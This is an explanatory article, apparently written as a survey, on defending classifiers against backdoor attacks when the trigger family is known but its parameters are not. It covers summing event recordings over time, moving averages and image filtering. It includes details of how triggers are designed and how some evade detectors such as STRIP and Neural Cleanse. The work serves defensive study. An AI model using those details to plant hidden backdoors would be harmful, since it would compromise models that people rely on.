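# Defending against backdoor attacks when the attack family is known but its parameters are not

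## Backdoors, attack families and hidden parameters

A backdoor is a behaviour hidden in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. The trigger is a change to the input, such as a coloured square in the corner of a photograph, a faint texture over the whole picture, or a short delay in a recording. On any other input the model works as its user expects, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Some papers call a backdoor a "trojan".

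Attackers have an opportunity to plant backdoors because few people build a model entirely by themselves. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), describes users who get their training data from a third party, users who train on a third party's platform, and users who download a finished model. An attacker who supplies only data has the least control, while one who supplies the finished model controls nearly everything except what the user does to an input before it reaches the model.

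Defenders sometimes know the general form of an attack but not its details. For example, a company that trains an image classifier on photographs from the web may have good reason to fear small patches, since so many published attacks use them, but not know which patch to expect, where in the image it will appear, or what label it will produce.

### From altered examples to a triggered input

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) carried out the first attack of this kind on a deep network. They copied a random share of the training images from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They added one bright pixel to the bottom right corner of each copy and gave the copies false labels, such as 5 for an image of a 1. Then they trained the network on the original images and the copies together. Because the bright pixel predicts the false labels very well, the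 network learns to give those labels when the pixel is present and otherwise to read the digit.

To use the backdoor, the attacker lights the same pixel in a new image. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. In the least successful pairing, the network failed to give the attacker's label on 0.09 per cent of triggered images. Across all pairings, its error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without the backdoor. Testing the network on held-out images would not reveal the backdoor, because none of those images carries the pixel. The same method worked on photographs of American traffic signs. When the trigger was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note, the network classified about 90 per cent of stop signs bearing it as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their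 office, and the network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

Three quantities recur in almost every study of such attacks. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, give a convenient notation for them. Let f be the model, x an input and y its correct label. Let T(x; τ) be the same input with the trigger applied, where τ stands for the details of the trigger, and let y* be the target label, the answer that the attacker wants. If the attacker has altered M of the N training examples, then:

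- clean accuracy = Pr[ f(x) = y ], the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger;
- attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x; τ)) = y* ], the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants;
- poisoning rate = M / N, the share of training examples that the attacker has altered.

Papers use different denominators for attack success rate and poisoning rate, so anyone comparing these rates across papers has to check the denominators first. Abbasi and colleagues calculate attack success rate over the whole test set. On a balanced test set with ten classes, a model with no backdoor would then score about 10 per cent, because a tenth of the images already belong to the target class. *Temporal Poisoning* (Riaño, Picek and colleagues, 2026) excludes the target class, which is better practice. It also gives the poisoning rate as a share of the target class alone. Its smallest setting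 on one dataset is 1 per cent by that measure, or 59 examples, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the full training set.

A person who looks through the data can notice false labels, such as an image of a 1 labelled 5. A clean-label attack avoids this risk by altering inputs but leaving their correct labels in place. The attacker usually alters only examples that already belong to the target class. But the model can classify those examples well without the trigger, so training on them does little to teach it the trigger. Li and colleagues describe an early clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues, who got around this problem by distorting the chosen images to make their ordinary features less useful before adding the trigger.

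### A family and its parameters

An attack family is a set of attacks that share one general form and differ only in their parameters. In the notation above, a family of triggers is

F = { T(·; τ) : τ ∈ Θ },

where τ is a vector of parameters and Θ is the set of values that it may take. A defender who knows the family knows T and Θ. The particular τ is the attacker's secret. So are the target label, the number and identity of the poisoned examples, and the random seed behind the attacker's random choices. All of these together are the hidden parameters.

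A single formula can hold more than one family. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, write a triggered image as

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)·p + α·x).

Here m is a mask that is 1 at every pixel the trigger touches and 0 elsewhere, p is the pattern, and α is the transparency. If α is zero and m covers a small square, the formula gives a patch, in which the pattern replaces the pixels underneath. If α is close to one and m covers the whole image, it gives a blended pattern, which is a faint overlay. Xu and colleagues used square patches of 2 by 2 to 5 by 5 pixels at random places, and overlays that made up between 5 and 20 per cent of the image. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the blended attack, wanted poisoned images that a human inspector could not tell from clean ones. Li and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues found that even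 weak random noise can serve as the pattern.

Timing triggers do not fit the formula because they add no pattern and only move what is already there. They apply to data with a time axis, such as recordings from event cameras, which report changes in brightness pixel by pixel instead of taking full pictures. *T-Backdoor* (Miah, Vu and Bi, 2026) attacks spiking neural networks, which process such recordings as pulses over time. The simplest trigger delays the recording by d frames, so frame k of the triggered recording is frame k − d of the original, and the opening frame fills the gap at the start. Other triggers change the playback speed by a factor r or swap a chosen number of pairs of frames.

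| Family | What the trigger does | Trigger parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Replaces a small region of the image | Size, shape, place, colours |
| Blended pattern | Mixes a faint pattern into the whole image | Pattern, transparency |
| Shift in timing | Moves the whole recording along the time axis | Length and direction of the shift, treatment of the ends |

In the last entry in the table, Riaño and colleagues also study a shift, but theirs wraps around, moving the end of the recording to the beginning. A defender who models one version but faces the other has assumed a slightly wrong attack family.

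The two studies also report very different results, which suggests that knowing an attack's family reveals little about how dangerous it is. Miah and colleagues relabel their poisoned recordings and report attack success rates near 100 per cent for their timing triggers. Riaño and colleagues keep the correct labels, and their shift almost never works. Its best attack success rate is 22 per cent, and most are close to zero. A different timing trigger from the same study, which squeezes the whole recording into a short burst, reached 100 per cent with just those 59 examples. The two studies used different networks and treated the ends of the recording differently, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

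### How much the family leaves open

Take a training set of 50,000 colour images, 32 by 32 pixels each, in ten equal classes. An attacker stamps a 3-by-3 patch on 500 of them and relabels those 500. The poisoning rate is 500 / 50,000, or 1 per cent. (Had this been a clean-label attack on one class, Riaño and colleagues would call the same 500 images a rate of 10 per cent, because each class holds 5,000.)

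Suppose the defender knows all of this except the attacker's particular choices. The left edge of the patch can sit in any of 32 − 3 + 1 = 30 columns and its top edge in any of 30 rows, which makes 900 positions. With ten possible target labels, there are 9,000 combinations of position and label. The patch has nine pixels with three colour values each, and each value has 256 levels, so there are about 10^65 possible colourings. The number of ways to pick 500 images out of 50,000 has more than 1,200 digits.

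A computer can quickly run a finished model on nine thousand variants of an image, although training a new model for each one would take a great deal of computation. The 27 unknown colour values put a complete search out of reach, and a blended pattern is worse, with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of them. By contrast, a wrap-around shift in a recording of 16 frames has only 15 possible values, so with ten labels a defender could try all 150 combinations. Knowing the family therefore helps the defender much more in some cases than in others.

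These counts probably overstate how hard defence is, because a defender does not always have to find the right combination. If some treatment of the images disables every 3-by-3 patch, whatever its position and colours, the defender does not need to search the 10^65 possibilities. However, the treatment must not ruin the clean images.

### Who retrains, and with what

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) distinguishes a model trainer, who holds the training data and controls the training, from a model recipient, who receives a trained model and can access its parameters. The paper is about language models, but this distinction between defenders applies generally.

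The trainer retrains by changing the data or the procedure and then training on the suspect data again, usually from scratch. The 50,000 examples include all the poisoned ones, but the trainer doesn't know which they are. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) assumes a trainer of this sort who has no other data and cannot be sure the set is poisoned.

The model's recipient has no poisoned examples to find. Retraining here means fine-tuning, which is training the delivered weights a little further, typically on a small clean dataset. In *Plato's Form* (2026), the recipient never sees the original training data but may fine-tune the model, do arithmetic on its parameters, and train auxiliary models on public or synthetic data.

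Fine-tuning on clean data does not always remove a backdoor, as Gu and colleagues showed in their first paper on the subject. They took a backdoored network for American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9 per cent on clean Swedish signs and 61.6 per cent on signs with the trigger. A network with no backdoor, retrained the same way, scored 72.7 and 70.2 per cent. The earlier layers were not retrained, and they evidently still responded to the trigger.

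### What the defender knows about the attack

A defender's knowledge of the attack is separate from their access to the model. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 defence papers, records separately whether a defender knows that a backdoor exists, knows the trigger, or knows only properties such as its size or location. For most purposes, three levels of knowledge about the attack are enough.

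At the lowest level, the defender knows nothing about the attack. The auditor in *STEP* (2026) does not know the attacker's strategy, the trigger or the target class, and is not allowed to retrain the model, only to send it inputs and read its outputs. The trainer in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* knows equally little about the backdoor but has full control of the training. In the worked example, a defender at this level could not have counted the 900 positions, because they would have had no reason to consider a patch.

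At the highest level of knowledge, the defender knows the exact trigger, and the defence is almost routine. A trainer can search the data for the patch and remove every image that contains it. A recipient of a trained model can add the patch to correctly labelled images and fine-tune the model on them until it ignores the patch. Defenders seldom know the trigger, however, because a sensible attacker keeps it private.

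The intermediate case is a defender who knows only the attack family. Security analysts assume that methods are public and only keys are secret, because a widely used method eventually leaks and is much harder to replace than a key. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar assumption in the security game for its proof, where the defender knows the general attack algorithm but not its randomness, the trigger or the target class.

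It is not always clear whether a defense belongs to the middle level, where the defender knows the attack family but not its parameters. Both defenders in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* know what behaviour the attacker wants, such as complying with harmful requests, but not the trigger. They know a family of behaviours, then, but not what form the trigger takes. Xu and colleagues present their detector as free of assumptions about the attacker's strategy, yet they train it on models with triggers drawn from the formula for patches and blends. In practice, that puts it much nearer to family knowledge than to none. The detector also did well on attacks outside the training mix, though they concede that the formula does not capture every kind of trigger.

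### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Researchers describe both attackers and defenders as "adaptive". Choudhary and colleagues allow for an adaptive defender, one who can adjust to a known attack. Xu and colleagues write of an adaptive attacker who knows key parts of their detector. Riaño and colleagues use the word in both senses in one paper. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses "adaptive attackers" but also the clearer phrase "defence-aware attacker".

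From here on, a family-aware defender is one who knows the attack family but not its hidden parameters, and a defence-aware attacker is one who knows the defence and designs the attack against it.

The two cases differ in whether the attacker or the defender moves last. Riaño and colleagues fixed their timing triggers first, then built a detector that measures how the events in a recording spread over time, which those triggers disturb. With its threshold set to allow one false alarm per hundred clean recordings, the detector caught every recording with either of two triggers and 93 to 94 per cent of those with the shift. An attacker who moved second could look for a trigger that leaves those measurements undisturbed, and Riaño and colleagues say their result is not evidence of robustness against such an attacker.

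## Summing or smoothing over the dimension that carries the trigger

A defender can try to disable every trigger in a family at once by passing each input through an operation g before the model receives it. Suppose that

g( T(x; τ) ) = g(x) for every input x and every τ in Θ.

A model h that receives only the output of g then makes the same prediction with or without the trigger, because h(g(T(x; τ))) = h(g(x)). This holds for any weights, even if h was trained on poisoned data. The defender needs to know T and Θ to choose g, but not which τ the attacker picked. Such a g is usually called invariant to the family.

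It is hard to find an operation that discards what the trigger changes but keeps what the task requires. Invariance alone is easy to get. An operation that turns every input into a blank image is invariant to every attack family, but no model can classify the result.

The poisoned examples stay in the training set, but the model no longer learns the trigger from them. In a clean-label attack, g turns the poisoned example (T(x; τ), y) into (g(x), y), which is what the defender would have trained on without the attack. If the attacker also changed the label to y*, the example becomes (g(x), y*), an ordinary input with a wrong label (label noise).

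Label noise can lower a model's accuracy, but it can't hide a backdoor in it. If an attacker relabels 10 per cent of the examples in every class except the target class, the other 90 per cent still have the right labels, so a model that fits the majority still answers correctly. Relabelling most of one class could make the model misclassify that class, but it would do so with or without the trigger, and a test on clean data would show the error.

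### Event recordings and spiking networks

Timing triggers are the clearest case, because many of them only move what a recording already contains. Each event in a recording from an event camera has a pixel, a time and a polarity, which is positive if the pixel became brighter and negative if it became darker. To prepare a recording for a network, engineers divide it into K time steps and count the events at each pixel and polarity in each step. If X[k] is the grid of counts for step k, the sum over time is

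R = X[1] + X[2] + … + X[K].

R is a single image showing the total number of events each pixel produced. A trigger that moves events in time without adding or removing any leaves R unchanged.

A spiking network does respond to the timing of its inputs. Each neuron holds a running value, the membrane potential. At every step, the neuron multiplies its potential by a fixed factor below 1 and adds the new input. If the result passes a threshold, the neuron emits a pulse, called a spike, and its potential returns to zero. With a factor of 0.5, a threshold of 1, and two inputs of 0.6 each, the neuron fires if both inputs arrive at the same step, because the potential reaches 1.2. If the second arrives two steps after the first, the first has shrunk to 0.15, so the potential reaches only 0.75 and the neuron does not fire, even though the total input is still 1.2.

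### An attack that changes no totals

Riaño and colleagues built their clean-label attack on this gap between totals and timing. Their triggers change the time of every event but not its pixel or polarity. The burst trigger moves all events into one of 16 steps. The front-loading trigger moves them towards the start. In a recording of length 1, for example, it might move an event from time t to t². The third trigger, the wrap-around shift, almost never worked.

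They tested the triggers on three sets of event-camera recordings. N-MNIST was recorded by moving the camera over still images of handwritten digits. CIFAR10-DVS also comes from still images, which show animals and vehicles. DVS-Gesture shows people making hand and arm gestures. On each set they attacked a convolutional spiking network and a small spiking transformer. They trained each network first on clean data and then on data with poisoned examples in the target class. They poisoned 10 per cent of that class, or 50 per cent for DVS-Gesture, where the class has only 97 training recordings. The percentages below are averages over three random seeds.

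| Recordings and network | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, attacked | Attack success rate, burst | Attack success rate, front-loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST, convolutional | 99 | 99 | 100 | 69 |
| N-MNIST, transformer | 99 | 97–98 | 100 | 99 |
| DVS-Gesture, convolutional | 78 | 77 | 84 | 73 |
| DVS-Gesture, transformer | 93 | 67–70 | 100 | 53 |
| CIFAR10-DVS, convolutional | 62 | 54–55 | 78 | 100 |
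| CIFAR10-DVS, transformer | 60 | 46–49 | 63 | 100 |

The attack often works, but it can be noticeable. A user who expected 93 per cent accuracy on clean gestures and got 70 would suspect a problem. On N-MNIST, clean accuracy shows almost no sign of the attack. The triggers also need the poisoned training to work. When Riaño and colleagues added them to the inputs of an N-MNIST network trained on clean data, the network assigned the target label to at most 1.18 per cent of recordings from other classes.

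The hidden parameters greatly affect how often the attack succeeds. On the gesture recordings, a burst in the first step succeeded 82 per cent of the time and a burst in the middle only 18 per cent. But these parameters make no difference to a defender who sums over time. Riaño and colleagues compared the summed images with and without each trigger and found no difference at any pixel.

### Where a defence discards time

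Riaño and colleagues present these identical sums as an advantage for the attacker, because anyone who inspects only the summed image will find nothing. To test how far this advantage extends, they adapted five established defences to spiking networks, two of them in two versions, and compared them with their own timing detector. They sort the adaptations into three groups by how they handle the time axis. Some sum each recording before inspecting it, others keep the time steps separate, and the rest let the network process the full recording and then average its internal activity over time.

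Each defence looks for a different sign of an attack:

- STRIP lays a suspect recording over many clean ones and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously constant.
- Activation Clustering splits the internal activity for one class into two groups, hoping that one contains the poison.
- Spectral Signatures looks for poisoned examples along the main direction in which that activity varies.
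- Neural Cleanse performs trigger inversion, which means searching for an input change that acts like the attacker's trigger, and flags a class that an unusually small change can reach.
- Pruning removes neurons that seldom fire on clean data.

The results for the detectors that score individual recordings are based on a false-alarm rate of one per hundred clean recordings, so catching 1 per cent of the poisoned recordings is no better than chance.

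| Defence | Treatment of time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP, summed version | Summed at the input | 1 per cent caught in every test |
| STRIP, stepwise version | Kept | At most 2 per cent caught, apart from one result of 8 |
| Activation Clustering | Averaged after processing | No reliable detection |
| Spectral Signatures | Averaged after processing | 83 to 100 per cent of bursts and front-loading caught on two of six networks, inconsistent elsewhere |
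| Neural Cleanse, spatial version | Searches only for patterns that are constant in time | Target class flagged in 2 of 18 models |
| Neural Cleanse, timing version | Kept | A burst-like pattern found on every network |
| Pruning | Averaged after processing | Attack success rate unchanged on three of six networks, down by at most 28 points on the others |
| Detector by Riaño and colleagues | Kept | 93 to 100 per cent caught |

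The summed version of STRIP was bound to fail because its input was the same with or without the trigger. Keeping the time axis is not enough, though. The stepwise version of STRIP mixes the suspect's events with those of a clean recording, and Riaño and colleagues think this hides the change in timing. Li (2025), in *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks*, proposed a detector that reads membrane potentials over time. Miah and colleagues tested it on several kinds of trigger, and it caught most attacks on CIFAR10-DVS but none on N-Caltech101, a set of recordings made from photographs of objects.

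The detector by Riaño and colleagues computes the share of a recording's events that falls in each step, then checks how concentrated those shares are, how far they depart from the clean average, and whether they look like a shifted copy of it. It needs no model, so a defender could use it to clean the data before retraining. Three of its five measurements depend only on the sizes of the shares, not their order, so a trigger that swaps whole steps, such as one that Miah and colleagues used, cannot change them.

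A defender who wants invariance to timing has to sum the input over time before the network processes it, which leaves no trace of the trigger. Averaging the network's activity later can preserve one. Spectral Signatures uses activity averaged over time, yet on two networks it detected most or all of the burst and front-loading triggers. The neurons had already responded to the timing by firing more or less often, and the average preserved that difference. Riaño and colleagues checked that their image augmentation had not caused this result.

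The identity that makes inspecting the sums useless would also protect a model trained and run on them. For these triggers, this follows from the equation, but Riaño and colleagues did not test it, because they did not retrain any network on summed recordings. They expect that fine-tuning after pruning would restore clean accuracy but leave the backdoor in place, though they did not run that experiment either.

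Miah and colleagues tested fine-tuning on attacks with false labels. They gave the defender 500 clean recordings for N-MNIST and 100 for each of the other datasets, with the time axis intact. Fine-tuning left the attack success rate above 98 per cent in eight of the nine combinations of three timing triggers and three datasets. In the ninth, a delay on N-Caltech101, the success rate fell from 100 to 26 per cent, but clean accuracy also fell, from 76 to 66 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning is not a dependable substitute for removing the trigger from the inputs.

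### Bins and moving averages

Summing a whole recording over time discards all timing information. A defender might try summing within wider time bins instead, which keeps a rough record of when things happened.

Take a recording of eight steps with one event at each of steps 2, 3, 6 and 7. The attacker moves every event one step earlier, to steps 1, 2, 5 and 6. The total is four events in both cases. Now count the events in bins of two steps:

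| | Steps 1–2 | Steps 3–4 | Steps 5–6 | Steps 7–8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| With trigger | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The bins have turned an even recording into a striking pattern that a network could learn easily. Bins of four steps would hide this change, since each would hold two events with or without the trigger. But the defender can't rely on that. If the recording also had an event at step 5, the trigger would move it to step 4, in the first bin, and the counts would change from 2 and 3 to 3 and 2.

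Wider bins make such crossings rarer. If events are spread evenly over time and each moves by d steps, a fraction d/b of them crosses an edge between bins b steps wide. Only a bin that covers the whole recording has no inner edges, and even its total changes if the trigger pushes events off the end instead of wrapping them around.

A moving average has no fixed edges. It replaces the value at each step with the mean of w neighbouring values. Consider a single event that the attacker moves by d steps, where d is at most w. Without smoothing, the count falls by 1 at the old step and rises by 1 at the new one, so the summed absolute change is 2. After smoothing, the event appears as a plateau of height 1/w that is w steps long. The old and new plateaus overlap on w − d steps and cancel there. They differ on d steps at each end, by 1/w each time, so away from the ends of the recording the change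 is

2 × d × (1/w) = 2d/w.

With w = 8 and d = 1, the change is 0.25 instead of 2. With d = 4 it is 1, and once d reaches w, the plateaus no longer overlap and smoothing does not reduce the change. To cut the change to a tenth of its original size, the defender needs w of at least 10d. In a recording of 16 steps, that is possible for a shift of one step but not two.

The defender therefore has to guess the largest plausible d, a hidden parameter that summing makes irrelevant. How useful the guess is depends on what limits the attacker. In *Time Is All It Takes*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study attacks that change the timing of events, and distinguish limits on how far any one event moves, on the total distance that all events move, and on how many events move. If the total distance is at most D steps, the smoothed change is at most 2D/w, so a wider average helps. If the only limit is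 that at most n events move, the change can be as large as 2n even after smoothing, because each may move further than w.

### A weakened trigger can be learned again

Summing over time erases a trigger that changes the timing of events without adding or removing any, whereas a moving average only weakens it. This difference matters most to a defender who retrains on the poisoned data. A model already trained on the unsmoothed data learned the trigger at full strength and may not respond to a weakened one. But in smoothed training data, every poisoned example pairs the weakened trigger with the target label, so a model trained on that data can learn to respond to it.

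In principle the network can even undo the smoothing. Let y[k] be the mean of the w values of x up to and including step k. Subtracting neighbouring outputs gives y[k] − y[k−1] = (x[k] − x[k−w]) / w, and so

x[k] = x[k−w] + w·( y[k] − y[k−1] ).

If the recording starts from zeros, this recovers every original value in turn, so the moving average shrinks the trigger but destroys no information about it. Rounding the result, adding noise or dropping steps would destroy some information, though how much remains depends on the trigger. Blurring an image to remove a patch has the same problem.

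The results of Miah and colleagues suggest that a faint trigger is often enough for a backdoor attack to succeed. One of their triggers speeds up playback by a factor of 1.2, which in a ten-frame recording means dropping the sixth frame, moving the next few up and showing the last one twice. Its attack success rate was still between 96 and 98 per cent. A delay of one frame out of ten reached almost 100 per cent, and the rate fell only when they divided CIFAR10-DVS recordings into 20 frames, where it was 76 per cent. These models were trained on unsmoothed recordings, so the figures don't measure relearning after smoothing.

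In the same study, summing erases one timing trigger but only weakens the other two, which a defender could easily miss. Swapping frames leaves the sum unchanged. The delay repeats the opening frame and pushes out the last one, so the summed image changes by the difference between the two. On N-MNIST, the total number of events changes by only 0.09 per cent on average, but individual pixels can still differ. The slowest playback setting, a factor of 0.1, fills all ten positions with the opening frame, so the sum is ten times that frame and lacks everything that happened later. A defender who chose summing because "timing triggers conserve events" would be right about swaps but wrong about the delay and the playback change.

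Triggers that add events are even further from the assumed family. *Sneaky Spikes* (2023) placed static and moving patches in event recordings. Summing over time turns a static patch into a bright square and a moving one into a streak, and a network can learn either.

### Training, use, or both

The defender can apply the operation to the training data, to the inputs that the finished model receives, or to both.

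If the defender sums only the training data, the model can't learn the trigger, so the attacker has no backdoor to activate. Training this way is practical. *Adversarial attacks on spiking convolutional neural networks for event-based vision* used ordinary networks trained on summed N-MNIST recordings and transferred their weights to spiking networks, although not as a defence against backdoors. But the finished model still receives full recordings, and its neurons respond to timing. An attacker can't count on a fixed trigger, but may find other changes in timing that cause errors. Yu and colleagues did this to clean networks, using full access to the model to work out a new change for each recording. On gesture recordings, they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time while moving fewer than 2 per cent of the events.

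If the defender sums each recording over time only when the model is in use, the trigger can no longer change the output, even in a model with a backdoor. But the output may be wrong, because the model was trained on full recordings and now receives something quite different. If the defender puts the summed image into a single time step and leaves the others empty, the result is exactly what the burst trigger produces. If the attacker chose that step, the defence would activate the backdoor for every user. Spreading the sum evenly over all steps avoids this, but the model wasn't trained on that format either.

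Applying a moving average only when the model is used has the advantage that the model had no chance to learn the weakened trigger, but it may lower clean accuracy too much. Yu and colleagues tested simple filters at use, including smoothing over time, against their own attack. Moderate filtering lowered clean accuracy by tens of percentage points and barely reduced the attack's success. That attack adapts its changes to each recording, so filtering might work better against a fixed trigger, but the loss of clean accuracy would be the same.

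Summing in both training and use gives the full benefit. The model trains on the kind of input it will later receive, it learns no trigger from the poisoned examples, and rearranging events in time cannot affect its answer. This also defends against the attack by Yu and colleagues, which also keeps the number of events at each pixel. However, the model can no longer use timing for its own task.

### What the task loses

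Iyer, Chua and Li (2021), in *Is Neuromorphic MNIST Neuromorphic?*, measured how much accuracy is lost by summing over time, though they were studying datasets rather than attacks. They summed the events at each pixel, trained ordinary image classifiers on the results, and compared the classifiers' accuracy with published results from other methods.

| Recordings | Accuracy on summed images (per cent) | Best other method compared (per cent) |
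|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 99.23 | 99.61 |
| N-Caltech101 | 78.01 | 81.7 |
| DVS-Gesture, ten gestures | 71.01 | 97.4 |

The loss from summing is negligible for digits and small for objects, although the object classifier had the benefit of pretraining on a large collection of photographs. Both datasets were made from still pictures by moving either the camera or the picture. *STEMNIST* (2026) concludes from these results that converting still images in this way does not guarantee useful information in the timing. Two of the three datasets that Riaño and colleagues attacked also come from still pictures, so summing probably causes a smaller loss on such benchmarks than it would on recordings of real movement.

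The loss on gestures is about 26 points. Some of it may come from the classifier, a small network that Iyer and colleagues designed for the digits. But we should expect a large loss on this task anyway, because clockwise and counterclockwise arm rotations pass through the same places and leave similar sums.

Researchers disagree about how much gesture recognition depends on timing. *Spiking Neural Networks for Temporal Processing* (2025) compared training methods that model relations between time steps with one that does not. On N-MNIST and CIFAR10-DVS, leaving out those relations reduced accuracy little or not at all. On gestures, it traced the remaining errors mainly to shapes within single frames. *NeuroMorse* (2025) likewise reports that networks for common event datasets often lose little accuracy without timing. These findings are compatible with the poor result for summed gestures,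 because a single frame shows where the hand was at one moment, while the sum blurs the whole movement.

A defender who knows the attack family more precisely can discard less information. If they expect only swapped frames or a wrap-around shift by whole frames, the model can classify every frame separately, with its neurons reset in between, and average the answers. The average doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so neither trigger can change it. Classifying the frames separately also preserves the shapes that summing would blur. This guarantee doesn't extend to a burst or front-loading, which change what the frames contain.

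A defender can discard less timing information in speech. *Spiking Neural Networks for Temporal Processing* found only moderate accuracy on audio without relations between time steps. *Neuromorphic Sequential Arena* (2025) found that recognising spoken keywords often requires timing over short stretches, so a defender might keep short pieces intact and ignore only their order. Time-series forecasting also usually depends on order.

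Defenders could instead keep the timing and train the model to withstand changes to it. Yu and colleagues tried this on gesture data by including their attack in training. Clean accuracy fell from about 95 per cent to between 23 and 72 per cent, depending on the settings, and even the best result was close to what Iyer and colleagues got by summing.

In some tasks, the correct answer depends entirely on order. In Morse code, A is a dot followed by a dash, and N is the reverse. Both have the same sum, so a model that receives only sums cannot tell them apart, and if the two letters are equally common, it will get half of them wrong.

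## Filtering and transforming images before retraining

A defender of an image classifier can seldom erase a whole family of triggers exactly, the way summing over time erases triggers that only move events in time. For example, a faint overlay changes the same pixels that show the object. The defender can instead blur, compress or shift the image to damage the trigger more than the object. How well this works depends on the trigger's unknown parameters, and for many triggers spatial frequency matters most.

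### Spatial frequency and the traces of a trigger

Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness changes across an image. A clear sky has mostly low frequencies, while fur, print and sharp edges have high ones. Frequency is usually measured in cycles per pixel, so stripes that go from light to dark and back over 20 pixels have a frequency of 1/20, or 0.05. The finest possible stripes alternate at every pixel, which gives a frequency of 0.5.

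The Fourier transform and the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression uses, both rewrite an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Most of a photograph's content is in the low frequencies, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. A frequency trigger changes the strength of chosen waves instead of the values of chosen pixels. For such a trigger, the τ in T(x; τ) includes what Abbasi and colleagues call frequency coefficients.

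*Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) compared the average frequencies of clean images with those of images carrying one of eight existing triggers. The triggers included a white square, a watermark, a faint Hello Kitty picture and perturbations designed to be invisible. All eight added strong high-frequency content to images from CIFAR-10 (a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs of animals and vehicles), to larger photographs of celebrities, and to images of traffic signs.

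Triggers from different attack families contain high frequencies for different reasons. A patch is small and has sharp edges, so it contains many frequencies, including high ones. An overlay mixes two unrelated pictures, which makes neighbouring pixels less alike. Many invisible perturbations are themselves fine-grained patterns.

Zeng and colleagues then trained a detector on the DCTs of clean images and of images they had altered with random blocks, noise, shadows and overlays. It caught 98.5 per cent of triggered images on average, although its training data contained none of the tested triggers. A detector trained on the raw pixels of CIFAR-10 caught between 0 and 72 per cent, depending on the trigger.

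They describe the detector as needing no knowledge of the attack, but they chose the alterations because known attacks insert triggers in similar ways, so it does rely on knowledge of attack families. It also wrongly flags about 2 per cent of clean images on CIFAR-10 and 12 per cent on German traffic signs, rates that follow from the overall accuracy because half of the test images were clean. A defender who used it to clean a set of traffic signs before retraining would discard about one clean image in eight.

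The same study shows how to violate the detector's main assumption. Zeng and colleagues searched for a low-frequency pattern that pushed a clean classifier towards one label. At a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, this smooth trigger had an attack success rate of 97 per cent on CIFAR-10 and lowered clean accuracy by only one percentage point. It also defeated the detector by Xu and colleagues, which learns from simulated patches and blends. That detector's area under the ROC curve was 0.08 (0.5 is chance), and rose to 0.69 when its training included smooth triggers.

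Zeng and colleagues could also partly repair their own detector. After they fine-tuned it on the smooth trigger, it caught 89 per cent of unseen triggers made by filtering out high frequencies. When they instead fine-tuned it on patterns they had only filtered, it still missed the smooth trigger. A defender who simulates a family therefore needs to choose good examples from it.

### Gaussian blur

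A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The weights follow a bell curve whose width is s pixels. A wave of frequency f keeps its shape, but the blur multiplies its strength by

H(f) = exp(−2π²s²f²).

Take s = 1 and two triggers, each a single wave:

- At 0.4 cycles per pixel, H = exp(−3.16) ≈ 0.04, so the blur removes about 96 per cent of the trigger.
- At 0.05 cycles per pixel, H = exp(−0.049) ≈ 0.95, so the blur removes only about 5 per cent.

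To weaken the second trigger as much as the first, the defender must keep the product of s and f the same, which requires s = 8. On a 32-by-32 image, that blur would ruin the picture. Details that repeat every eight pixels would disappear, and even a wave as wide as the image would keep only 29 per cent of its strength.

Cutting a trigger to a tenth of its strength requires s of at least 0.34/f. A defender who expects "a frequency trigger" knows the formula but not f, so cannot choose s. A blur chosen for f = 0.4 leaves a trigger at f = 0.05 almost untouched, and one strong enough for f = 0.05 destroys the images. As with a moving average, a model retrained on blurred poisoned images can learn the weakened trigger.

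Whether a blur stops an attack can depend on a small difference in s. *Checkerboard* (2026) tests a clean-label attack that uses a fine, regular pattern. On CIFAR-10, a blur with s = 0.5 left the attack success rate between 96 and 100 per cent, depending on the trigger's strength. With s = 1 it fell to 0.67 per cent, while clean accuracy was 93.1 per cent instead of 94.3.

But a filter that works against one trigger can fail against another from the same attack family when only a hidden parameter differs. A plain average over 5-by-5 pixels reduced the attack success rate of the same pattern to about 1 per cent. For a lower-frequency version of the pattern, the rate was still 73 per cent.

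### Median filters, compression and movement

Blurring is one of many possible operations. In *DeepSweep*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried 71 of them on backdoored models. The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, when the defender applies a single operation when the model is used, without retraining it.

| Operation | Faint perturbation, whole image | Small pattern in a corner | Watermark, whole image |
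|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5 | 98 | 100 |
| Median filter | 68 | 28.5 | 82 |
| Random shrinking and padding | 65 | 62.5 | 94 |
| Random shift, rotation and scaling | 64.5 | 25 | 87 |

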